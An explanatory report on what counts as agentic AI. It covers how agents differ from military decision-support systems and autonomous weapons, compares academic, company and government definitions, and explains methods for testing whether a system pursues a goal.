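# Agentic AI: how to define it, how it differs from decision-support systems, and how it changes risk in politics and security

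## Decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and AI agents

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues goals over many steps with limited human supervision. It consists of AI agents, which are systems that act in some environment to achieve a goal and choose at least some of the steps themselves. An agent asked to arrange a conference might search for venues, write to several, compare the replies and book one. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about which systems count as agentic, and this matters in practice in politics and security, where a wrong action may be impossible to reverse.

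Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are both older than AI agents. A decision-support system advises a person, who then decides, while an autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for a person. Engineers can put AI agents to both uses.

### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system (DSS) is a computer tool that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations for decisions they make. A DSS that uses AI is usually called an AI-DSS. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide the work of these systems into three functions. A system may describe a situation by filtering large amounts of data and flagging what matters, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action. It can do one or all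 of these, and it can recommend an action without first showing the user a forecast.

Aircraft maintenance is a civilian example. The parts of an airliner produce constant readings on heat, strain and weather. A program describes this data when it shows an engineer which engine is running hot. If it also estimates that a pump will fail within forty flights, it predicts, and if it proposes changing the pump on Thursday, it recommends. The engineer still signs the work order. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) cite Lufthansa Technik's Digital Twin initiative, which plans maintenance from such data, and expect armed forces to use the same techniques.

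At a military headquarters, software might flag a vehicle in drone footage, forecast the route of the column it belongs to, and put the vehicle on a list of proposed targets. Targeting gets most of the attention, but in 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined two other uses. One was resupplying the US Army's artillery and missile units with ammunition, and the other was drawing up the daily schedule of air sorties, which planners now do on a 72-hour timeline. In both cases data was a bigger obstacle than software, because much of it was held by individual units in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

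### From management systems to machine learning

Computerised decision support developed in air defence and in business. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Power thinks the first system built around data was probably SAGE, the North American air-defence network completed in 1962. In business, the landmark was a 1966 experiment by Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard. Marketing and production managers had to agree on a production plan for laundry equipment, and they worked it out with a light pen on a 21-inch screen connected by modem to two Univac computers.

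Scott Morton then developed the theory with Anthony Gorry at MIT. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) asked which decisions a computer could take over and which it could only help with. They divided decision-making into three phases, taken from Herbert Simon's work on problem-solving: noticing that a situation calls for a decision, devising possible responses, and choosing one. In simple stock control, all three phases follow rules. When stock falls below a set level, the program uses a formula to calculate the order quantity and selects it automatically. If one phase can't be reduced to rules, a manager has to use judgement in that phase, and if none can, the computer can only provide data and display it usefully.

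Their working paper of February 1971 called the tools for these harder decisions "Management Decision Systems". By the autumn, in the *Sloan Management Review*, they had switched to "decision support systems", which Power counts as the first use of the term. Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, instead credits Peter Keen with coining it in the late 1970s. Power's date looks firmer, since it rests on a particular article. The date is less useful than the definition Averweg takes from Keen and Scott Morton's 1978 textbook, which refers to decisions where computers can be of value "but where the manager's judgment is essential". Much of today's argument about military AI is over whether that condition still holds in practice.

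Early decision-support systems varied widely. Steven Alter's field study of 56 systems, published in 1980, covered everything from electronic filing cabinets to "suggestion models" that proposed a specific decision. A program called MYCIN helped physicians diagnose blood diseases by applying rules to a patient's symptoms. Developers wrote such rules by hand. With machine learning, as Wood and colleagues describe it, developers instead expose a system to large volumes of data and let it pick up the patterns. Methods of this kind can recognise a tank in a video feed, search intercepted radio traffic or draft a briefing.

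An officer could patiently read through a decision tree to find the branch that had produced bad advice, but the trained neural networks that replaced decision trees have no such branch to read. Blanchard and Bruun put this opacity first among the known limits of military AI.

### The targeting cycle and autonomous weapons

Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle. Doctrines differ in detail, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published ones into four phases. The table shows what they say decision support can do in each phase.

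| Phase | What people do | What decision support can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Set the overall goals of the targeting effort | Little directly so far; wargaming may shape goals |
| 2. Target development | Identify targets, draw up lists, choose the means of attack | Nominate and rank targets, suggest munitions, estimate harm to civilians |
| 3. Execution | Find the target and attack it | Track the target, compare courses of action, show which weapons are available |
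| 4. Assessment | Judge whether the attack worked | Estimate the damage |

The phases overlap and loop back, and sometimes run at the same time. The attack takes place in phase 3, but the decision to use force may have begun in phase 1 or 2, when someone set an aim or added a name to a target list. Software can therefore greatly influence who is killed even if it is never connected to a weapon.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It operates only in phase 3. People decide in advance, in general terms, what it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to the specific things its sensors detect. With a decision-support system, the user makes the decision in each specific case. A supervisor may watch an autonomous weapon and may be able to call it off, but the weapon is still autonomous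 if it can attack without anyone's input.

This definition does not require AI. Some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines, as Blanchard and Bruun note. An anti-vehicle mine has a pressure plate as its sensor and a certain weight as its target profile. Once a soldier has armed and buried it, it can go off under a troop carrier or a school bus, and nobody chooses the moment or the victim. Most delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not made AI a condition either. They are concerned that AI would enable weapons to work in open, changing surroundings and to pick out individual people.

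Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues list several, including Israel's Harpy, an anti-radar weapon that chooses its final target within limits people set beforehand. Ukrainian firms now offer modules that let a drone finish its attack if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In the most ambitious projects, a commander would give an aircraft a broad goal and leave it to develop and carry out its own plan of attack. Developers are pursuing this mainly for air combat, usually with the aircraft as a "wingman" to a human pilot. Unlike a landmine, such a weapon would be an AI agent as well as an autonomous weapon.

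### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permission to act. Suppose an official in a procurement office wants to know which of the ministry's 40 supply contracts end before June, and wants a draft renewal letter for each of those. The work goes roughly like this:

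1. The official types the goal in ordinary words. The scaffold passes it to the model with a list of the available tools, such as opening files, searching the web or saving a draft email.
2. The model writes a plan: open the contracts folder, read the end dates, pick out the early ones, draft the letters.
3. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a set format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the call is to open the folder. The scaffold reads the call and runs it.
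4. The scaffold sends the result back to the model as an observation. Thirty-eight contracts have readable dates, and two are scanned images.
5. The model revises the plan. It calls a text-recognition tool on the two scans, obtains the dates and returns to the list. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, a few times or several hundred.
6. The run stops when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call, when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person halts it.

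Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, describe the same machinery as four modules, for perception, planning, action and learning. They trace the pattern back to planning programs such as STRIPS, which worked with symbols and explicit rules. Language models let users state the goal in plain language and let the agent cope with situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Rickli and Knappe describe agents that improve continuously through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, but in most language-model agents that training happens before release. The model itself does not change during a job. The scaffold stores text and feeds it back to the model, which can look like learning.

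Much therefore depends on the scaffold. If its tools only read files and save drafts, the procurement agent is close to a decision-support system, because the official reads the letters and decides whether to send them. If the ministry adds a tool for sending email and lets the agent use it freely, the same model can commit the ministry to another year with a bad supplier before anyone has read the letter. The ministry could also require the scaffold to pause for approval before each message. These changes leave the model unchanged, so an assessor who examines only the model will miss them. The scaffold may also let one agent hand parts of the job to others, in which case each agent's tools and permissions matter.

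### Automation, autonomy and goal-directedness

Discussions of agents often use "automated", "autonomous" and "goal-directed" as if they meant the same thing. They come apart in ordinary cases.

Automation means that a fixed procedure runs by itself. Gorry and Morton's stock-control rule is a pure example. The program compares the stock with a number, applies the formula and issues the order. The program will keep issuing orders to a supplier that has gone bankrupt.

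Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction or approval from a person. It depends on how people set up the system as well as on the system itself, so a system can become more autonomous without becoming more intelligent. Blanchard and Bruun use the example of the American Patriot missile system, which has two modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator then carries out the engagement. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target on its own.

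A system is goal-directed to the extent that we can explain its behaviour by saying it adjusts its actions to reach some outcome. The procurement agent used text recognition because two dates were still missing, and it would have skipped that step if all 40 files had been readable.

A landmine has a great deal of autonomy but almost no goal-directedness, since it does not adapt if trucks start driving around it. The procurement agent is strongly goal-directed but has very little autonomy when an official must approve every tool call. Rickli and Knappe hold that a system can be autonomous without being agentic but cannot be agentic without some autonomy. Even the closely supervised agent fits this account, because it still chooses the steps it submits for approval. A single question such as "is it autonomous?" therefore cannot settle whether a system is an agent.

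### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent is therefore expected to fail half of the tasks at its 50% horizon.

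*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the organisation's latest assessment, appeared on 20 November. Faisal (2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

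In April 2026, Rickli and Knappe judged agents "rather limited in their effectiveness". The autumn figures show that this view is out of date for software work with a checkable result, but it is still more accurate where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR's researchers asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

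Figures from inside OpenAI are just as uneven. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. According to the company's November figures, summarised by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

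Agents reach a week's work on METR's scale but complete less than half of the afternoon-sized jobs at OpenAI, probably because the tasks differ. METR mainly tests agents on self-contained software problems, while OpenAI counted jobs in a working company, where much of what an agent needs to know is in a large body of existing code or known only to colleagues. Most work in a ministry or a military headquarters is closer to the jobs at OpenAI, so the lower figure is the safer guide for assessing a system there.

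## Choosing a definition of agentic AI

Whether a system counts as agentic often depends on which definition an assessor picks. Figures on how many people use agents have the same problem. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that 99% of 1,000 business AI developers surveyed by IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult were exploring or developing agents. In a much larger survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, only about half of respondents used agents or planned to, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Stack Overflow defined agents as autonomous software that needs little or no direct human intervention. The surveys reached different kinds of developers, so wording can't explain the whole gap. Still, a developer whose chatbot can check a calendar might reasonably answer yes to one survey and no to the other.

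In most definitions, an agent acts towards some goal. The definitions differ on how many of the steps the agent must choose, whether it needs a memory or a language model, and whether a single agent is enough to make a system "agentic".

### Academic definitions

The broadest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. For them, an agent is anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and changing them through effectors, such as a motor or a piece of code that sends a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) still cites this definition as compatible with the company's own. Because of the words "can be viewed as", almost any device with an input and an output qualifies. Russell and Norvig meant the definition to help analyse systems and did not expect it to separate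 agents from non-agents.

Russell and Norvig's textbook also contains a stricter idea of an agent. According to Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, the textbook adds that AI agents operate autonomously, persist over time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. Two people can therefore both cite Russell and Norvig and disagree about whether the same program is an agent.

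Stan Franklin and Art Graesser tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs in their 1996 paper "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?" They required an agent to sense and act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program reads data and produces payments, but it doesn't meet this definition because its output normally has no effect on its next input and it stops after each run.

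Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings had offered two definitions the year before. Under the weak definition, an agent is autonomous, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The strong definition adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. An assessor can check for most of the weak definition's properties by watching the system work, but checking for the added ones first requires a theory of what it means for a machine to believe something. Wooldridge and Jennings also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" if researchers did not settle its meaning.

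*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, defines an agentic system as one that can keep taking actions that advance its goals over a long period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. The paper treats this as a matter of degree, so it doesn't need a threshold at which a system becomes an agent. The degree depends on four factors: how complex the goals are, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision.

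Bent combines a threshold with a scale. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- **Environmental impact.** Its actions change something outside it in a lasting, measurable way. A basic chatbot fails.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts them to circumstances. A system that only reacts to the latest input fails.
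- **State awareness.** It keeps an updated record of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions. A model that treats every input afresh fails.

If a system passes, Bent then rates it on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning and autonomy. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. A robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for complexity of goals because it pursues one objective with simple strategies, such as returning to its charger. It reaches the intermediate level for consistency over time because it stores a map and a cleaning history.

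Bent's minimum requirements leave it unclear whether a system that cannot learn counts. Bent excludes static expert systems (rule-based programs like MYCIN) partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner meets them even though Bent says it cannot improve with experience. A vendor could therefore argue either way about whether a rule-based system that acts qualifies.

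The meaning of "agent" has also changed. The earliest use that Bent found in AI research, from 1973, describes "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script", whereas many companies now define agents as systems that do not follow a script.

### Company definitions

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools, working out how to do what the user wants. In Anthropic's example, an agent handling an expenses claim reads the receipts, submits them, finds that the system has flagged a hotel charge for exceeding a cap the agent doesn't know about, and asks whether it should look up the policy before trying again.

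OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to control the steps of a task, selects tools as needed, and can stop and return control to the user. It excludes simple chatbots, single-turn uses of a model and programs that classify the mood of a text. The guide's examples are looser than its definition. In one, a "manager" agent calls Spanish, French and Italian agents to translate a phrase, and it is hard to see how these translators differ from single-turn uses of a model.

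OpenAI also requires an agent to use a language model, as does *Agentic AI*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE. This requirement makes sense in a guide for people building products on language models. In defence, it would exclude an AI system trained by reinforcement learning to fly a drone, however much planning the system did. An armed force that copied the wording into its policy would exempt some of the systems it most needs to assess.

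IBM's *What is agentic AI?* describes agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision. The system consists of agents, which IBM calls "machine learning models that mimic human decision-making". IBM's examples include trading bots and autonomous vehicles, and it also includes simple agents that perform one repetitive task. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead treats the agent as the whole software system, including one or more models. An assessor should prefer this wider definition because it includes the scaffold, the software around the models.

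Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* distinguishes agents, which make decisions independently, from assistants, which may recommend actions but leave the decision to the user, and bots, which follow set rules. These categories don't cleanly separate acting from advising, because Google also describes assistants as a type of agent and includes question-answering and chit-chat among the things conversational agents do.

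*What are AI Agents?*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, says that people set the goals and the agent chooses the actions. Slides from AWS (2025) add that a language model with tools is an agent only if it also has a loop in which it makes decisions autonomously. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy uses a broader definition, which counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's researchers chose it because they were studying 998,481 tool calls by customers' software and often couldn't tell whether a loop existed, since they had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions. This definition would include many fixed programs that Anthropic's April definition excludes.

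The consulting firm McKinsey has the broadest definition. It defines an agent as software that "has the agency to act" for a user or system, but does not explain "agency". McKinsey's *What is an AI agent?* counts customer-service chatbots and models that write sonnets on request as rudimentary agents. *Agentic AI explained*, also from McKinsey, distinguishes agentic AI from software that only generates text, so by McKinsey's wording, a model that writes a sonnet would be an agent but not agentic.

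### What surveys of the definitions found

*Lost in Definition*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares leading firms' definitions on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. All the firms required autonomy, but they varied on the other six.

Even organisations that agree agentic AI is autonomous mean different things by autonomy. CSIS found that IBM and AWS describe a range from simple agents that follow strict rules to agents that update their behaviour from experience. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots from the range, while McKinsey appears to include them. Little has changed since 1999, when a textbook on multi-agent systems, cited by Bent, described autonomy as the only point of general agreement.

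In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own comparison of definitions, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. In it, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto identified the features that existing definitions mention most often and mapped them to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. PPC Land reports that all 18 sources they reviewed mention objectives and outputs, which for agents are usually actions. Most mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention influence on the environment and the ability to adapt, and only four mention data or input.

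The OECD found more agreement than CSIS did, largely because the two surveys compared different features. CSIS did not include goals or actions among its seven features, so it could not have found that firms agree on them. The OECD's template has no separate place for memory or planning, on which CSIS found firms divided. Together, the surveys suggest broad agreement that an agent acts towards an objective with some autonomy, but little agreement on how much autonomy it needs or what else it must have.

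Singapore's government included a definition of agentic AI in its framework for companies that deploy the technology, launched on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes agents as AI systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, and adds that this "usually" involves some independent planning and action. Because of the word "usually", a tool that works out a ten-step resupply plan for a military headquarters and only displays it to staff could count as an agent, whereas a definition that requires action would make it a decision-support system.

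### Whether "AI agent" and "agentic AI" differ

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI "generally refers to" several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. In the AWS slides, "agentic system" similarly refers only to groups of agents that choose how to work together.

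Anthropic uses the words in nearly the opposite way to the OECD. Its *Building effective agents* uses "agentic systems" as the wider category, which includes both agents and workflows, where code written in advance fixes the order of the steps. A fixed workflow is therefore agentic for Anthropic, even though it is not an agent. The OECD would count a coding agent working alone as an agent, but not normally as agentic AI. Lawyers summarising Singapore's framework also differ, with CMS applying the definition to agents and Rajah & Tann applying it to agentic AI systems that use agents.

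One reason to distinguish groups of agents from single agents is that when agents hand work to one another, an early mistake can spread, and investigators may struggle to establish which agent caused the damage. But the number of agents is an engineering choice that can change with a software update. Anthropic reports that its coding product, Claude Code, worked in a single conversational thread in 2025 and now hands parts of a job to subagents. Under the OECD's usage, that update could have moved the product into a new category even if customers kept giving it the same tasks.

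The number of agents also does not show how much supervision a system needs. One agent with access to a ministry's payment system can do more harm than ten that sort photographs. It is simpler to call a system agentic if it has at least one agent, and to record the number of agents separately.

### Testing four systems

Four simple systems show where the definitions part:

- A thermostat switches on the heating when a room falls below 19 degrees.
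- A chatbot answers questions in text. It has no tools and keeps nothing between conversations.
- A fixed workflow sorts a ministry's letters. A language model assigns each letter to one of six subjects, and ordinary code forwards it to the matching department.
- A coding agent receives a report of a software fault. It searches the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until they pass.

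| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot | Fixed workflow | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, broad wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak sense | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues | Very low | Low | Low | High |
| Bent | No | No | No | Yes, if it tracks its state |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
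| Anthropic, April 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes |
| McKinsey | Unclear | Yes, rudimentary | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, "AI agent" | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

Bent, OpenAI and McKinsey give their own verdicts on chatbots. Most of the other entries come from applying each definition's wording to the system.

A thermostat meets definitions that require only sensing and acting. It even meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition, because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it reads next, though calling 19 degrees its "own agenda" is a stretch. It does not meet definitions that require planning or choosing steps. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper also uses the thermostat as an example of autonomy without agency. A definition broad enough to include thermostats does no harm in an engineering textbook, but a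 procurement rule that used it would subject every heating system to review.

Whether a chatbot is an agent depends on whether producing text counts as acting. McKinsey treats it as acting. OpenAI's *Building agents* excludes systems that only answer questions, but a system that connects to other systems and takes action for the user can be an agent. Singapore's wording leaves the question open, because a chatbot can write a multi-step plan on request. Product names are little help, because OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* refers to "ChatGPT in agent mode", so the same product may be a chatbot in one mode and an agent in another.

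The fixed workflow causes the most trouble in practice because vendors often sell such systems as agents. The language model makes a real decision about each letter, and the letter then moves on without anyone checking. But the model can't add a step, such as writing back to ask for a missing page, so Anthropic's April definition and OpenAI's exclude the fixed workflow. The AWS slides call a very similar ticket-sorting program an "agentic workflow" while stating that such workflows do no autonomous planning. IBM's allowance for simple agents and Google's mention of "workflow agents" could be read as including the fixed workflow.

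A system that falls outside the definition can still be dangerous. If the ministry built a workflow that refused benefit claims instead of sorting letters, the workflow could harm thousands of people even though it chose none of its own steps.

Everyone accepts the coding agent because it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Bent attaches a condition because a language model with tools may or may not keep track of its environment, depending on how developers build it. *Agency in Humans and AI* uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. By this definition, a coding agent asked to explain one line of code is still an agent while it does a chatbot's job.

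### Agency in the system or in its setting

These tests mostly treat agency as a property of the system. CSIS calls this an internalist view and describes two alternatives from philosophy. On an embodied view, agency is inseparable from a system's interaction with its surroundings, so evaluators would watch how an undersea vehicle handles unpredictable currents instead of inspecting its software. On a relational view, agency arises from the relations among technology, people and institutions, so evaluators would ask how a planning tool changes a military staff's work and whether junior officers still feel able to question its proposals.

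CSIS recommends the relational view as the main approach for defence. It describes a force that buys what the vendor markets as a simple planning assistant, then discovers that staff debate their options less and that nobody knows who is responsible for a flawed decision. Someone who inspected only the model could easily miss these problems.

The relational view picks out tools that matter to an organisation, but many of these are not agents. A new spreadsheet or a redesigned form, for example, can also change how a staff makes decisions. The relational view is therefore more useful for assessing a system's effects than for classifying it. CSIS would keep the other two views for narrower jobs, such as testing a model or certifying a vehicle.

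### Whether to keep the word

Bent argues that "agent" has become too diluted, starting with two papers from one prominent AI conference. One used "agents" for language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other for programs that learned games such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Benchmark makers also test different abilities under the same name. Despite the paper's title, Bent wants to keep the word and repair it.

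The computer scientist Andrew Ng accepts a less strict definition. He says a model prompted once is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through repeated steps clearly is, with a grey zone between them. People who favour a broad definition worry that a strict one would stifle new ideas and exclude useful research. Bent replies that the breadth of the current definition already hinders research, and that a graded scale leaves room for new kinds of system.

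A more radical answer is to drop the general term and describe the specific system. The title of Wood and colleagues' *Stop Saying "AI"* gives similar advice about an even broader term. A military lawyer learns more from "software that ranks targets from drone footage and cannot release a weapon" than from "agentic AI". But a parliament can't legislate for each product by name, and a defence ministry with hundreds of systems needs some way to group them. Willison's main complaint in *Building effective agents* is that people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition. Stating the definition in each contract or report would remove much of that confusion.

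People who keep the term "agentic AI" still have to choose between a threshold and a scale. A threshold suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a law applies or whether a new purchase needs extra testing. But it also gives vendors a reason to label their products as above or below it. CSIS warns that some vendors call basic automation an "agent" to charge more, while others call powerful tool-using systems "assistants" to avoid scrutiny.

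A scale helps to judge how much an update has changed a system or which of two products needs longer trials. It doesn't show when a legal duty begins, and systems with similar scores can differ greatly. Bent gives the robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant the same intermediate rating for autonomy, although the assistant can arrange its owner's travel and make phone calls. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel address this by rating a system's autonomy and its effect on the world on separate scales.

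Someone assessing a single system needs to apply the threshold before the scale. The most useful threshold for politics and security is whether the system acts towards a goal and chooses some of the steps itself. It requires neither a language model nor learning, so it covers the drone pilot that OpenAI's wording would exclude. It also covers the procurement agent, even when an official must approve every tool call. Of the four test systems, only the coding agent meets the threshold. If the ministry later lets the model in its letter-sorting workflow decide which records to search before forwarding a letter, the workflow becomes an agent too, and someone has to assess it again.

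## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

To count as an agent, a system must act towards a goal and choose some of the steps itself. Evaluators can usually tell from the log of a run who chose the steps. It is harder to establish that the system is pursuing a goal, because a lot of behaviour only looks purposeful. For example, a robot that has memorised the way out of a building will take the same corridors as a robot that is trying to get out. If a door on that route is locked, only the robot that is trying to get out will look for another way.

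### The intentional stance

According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. For example, we can usually come close to predicting a chess program's next move by asking which move would help it win, without tracing the current through its chips. The stance requires no view on whether the program is conscious, and it suits an assessor who can't see the vendor's code.

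The intentional stance also fits a thermostat. Anyone who assumes that the thermostat wants the room at 19 degrees and believes it is 17 will correctly predict that the heating comes on. A defender of the stance can reply that "switches on below 19" predicts this just as well without any mention of wanting, whereas no short rule predicts which file a coding agent will open next. But this reply makes goal pursuit partly a matter of what the observer finds convenient, which is awkward if a legal duty depends on whether a system pursues a goal.

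Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point to another difficulty with judging a system only by what it does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider and water could get past.

### Changing what the actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects on the world. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the opposite one. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left gets it 30% of the time, so a hungry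 mouse goes right, just as a mouse that always turns right would.

The test that separates them goes like this:

1. Name the outcome the system supposedly pursues and the action it normally takes to get there.
2. Change the world so that a different action now works better. Here, put the cheese on the left 90% of the time.
3. Let the system find out about the change, either by telling it or by letting it learn over repeated trials.
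4. Watch what it does. A mouse that pursues cheese switches to the left, while a mouse with a habit keeps turning right.
5. As a control, break the link between action and outcome, for instance by moving the mouse at random whatever it does. A mouse that pursues cheese now has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. If its choices still follow the cheese, it is reacting to a signal instead of acting to get something.

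The same method distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting its behavior to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

An assessor could test whether a coding agent pursues a goal by redirecting its editing tool to a copy of the project, so that its usual edits no longer affect the tests. An agent that is trying to make the tests pass should notice that the results haven't changed and look for the files the tests use. A fixed script will edit the copy and report that it has finished. The assessor also needs to check that the system can detect the change, because a system that never learns of it will fail however strongly it pursues the goal.

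The thermostat also fails the test, because if an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a new environment, while the finished policy is fixed and generally does not.

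That verdict could mislead a weapons reviewer. A drone-piloting system trained by reinforcement learning may respond skilfully to everything its training covered, yet fail to adapt if damage reverses its controls. It would fail the strict test, even though its behaviour in ordinary flight would still serve the goal its training rewarded. Kenton and colleagues say that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system. Language-model agents also use frozen models, but the scaffold gives them information about the change as text, so they can revise a plan during a task, though experiments are needed to establish whether they do.

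### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

The causal test gives a yes-or-no result. MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts a system's choices.

Suppose a supply agent picks one of four depots for each delivery, and an assessor suspects that it aims for the fastest delivery. Random guessing would give each depot a probability of 0.25. The assessor builds a model of an agent with that goal. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to the depot that can deliver fastest and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other three. To score each decision, the assessor divides the probability the model gave to the chosen depot by 0.25 and takes the natural logarithm of the result.

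| Probability the goal model gave to the choice made | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | ln(0.90/0.25) = 1.28 |
| 0.50 | ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69 |
| 0.25 | ln(0.25/0.25) = 0 |
| 0.033 | ln(0.033/0.25) = −2.01 |

If the agent picks the fastest depot every time, the goal scores 1.28 per decision. If the agent picks a different depot once in ten decisions, the average falls to 0.95, because a confident wrong prediction lowers the score a lot. A goal that predicts no better than chance scores zero.

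The published measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares a range of models for the same goal instead of fixing the 0.9 in advance. The models range from one that always takes the worst option, through one that chooses at random, to one that always takes the best. The score is based on whichever model best predicts the behaviour. If an agent always picks the fastest depot, that model gives the depot a probability of 1, so the score reaches its maximum for four options, ln 4, or about 1.39. The score cannot fall below zero, because the random model is always available. In a simplified version of the mouse example with only two options and no ice, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

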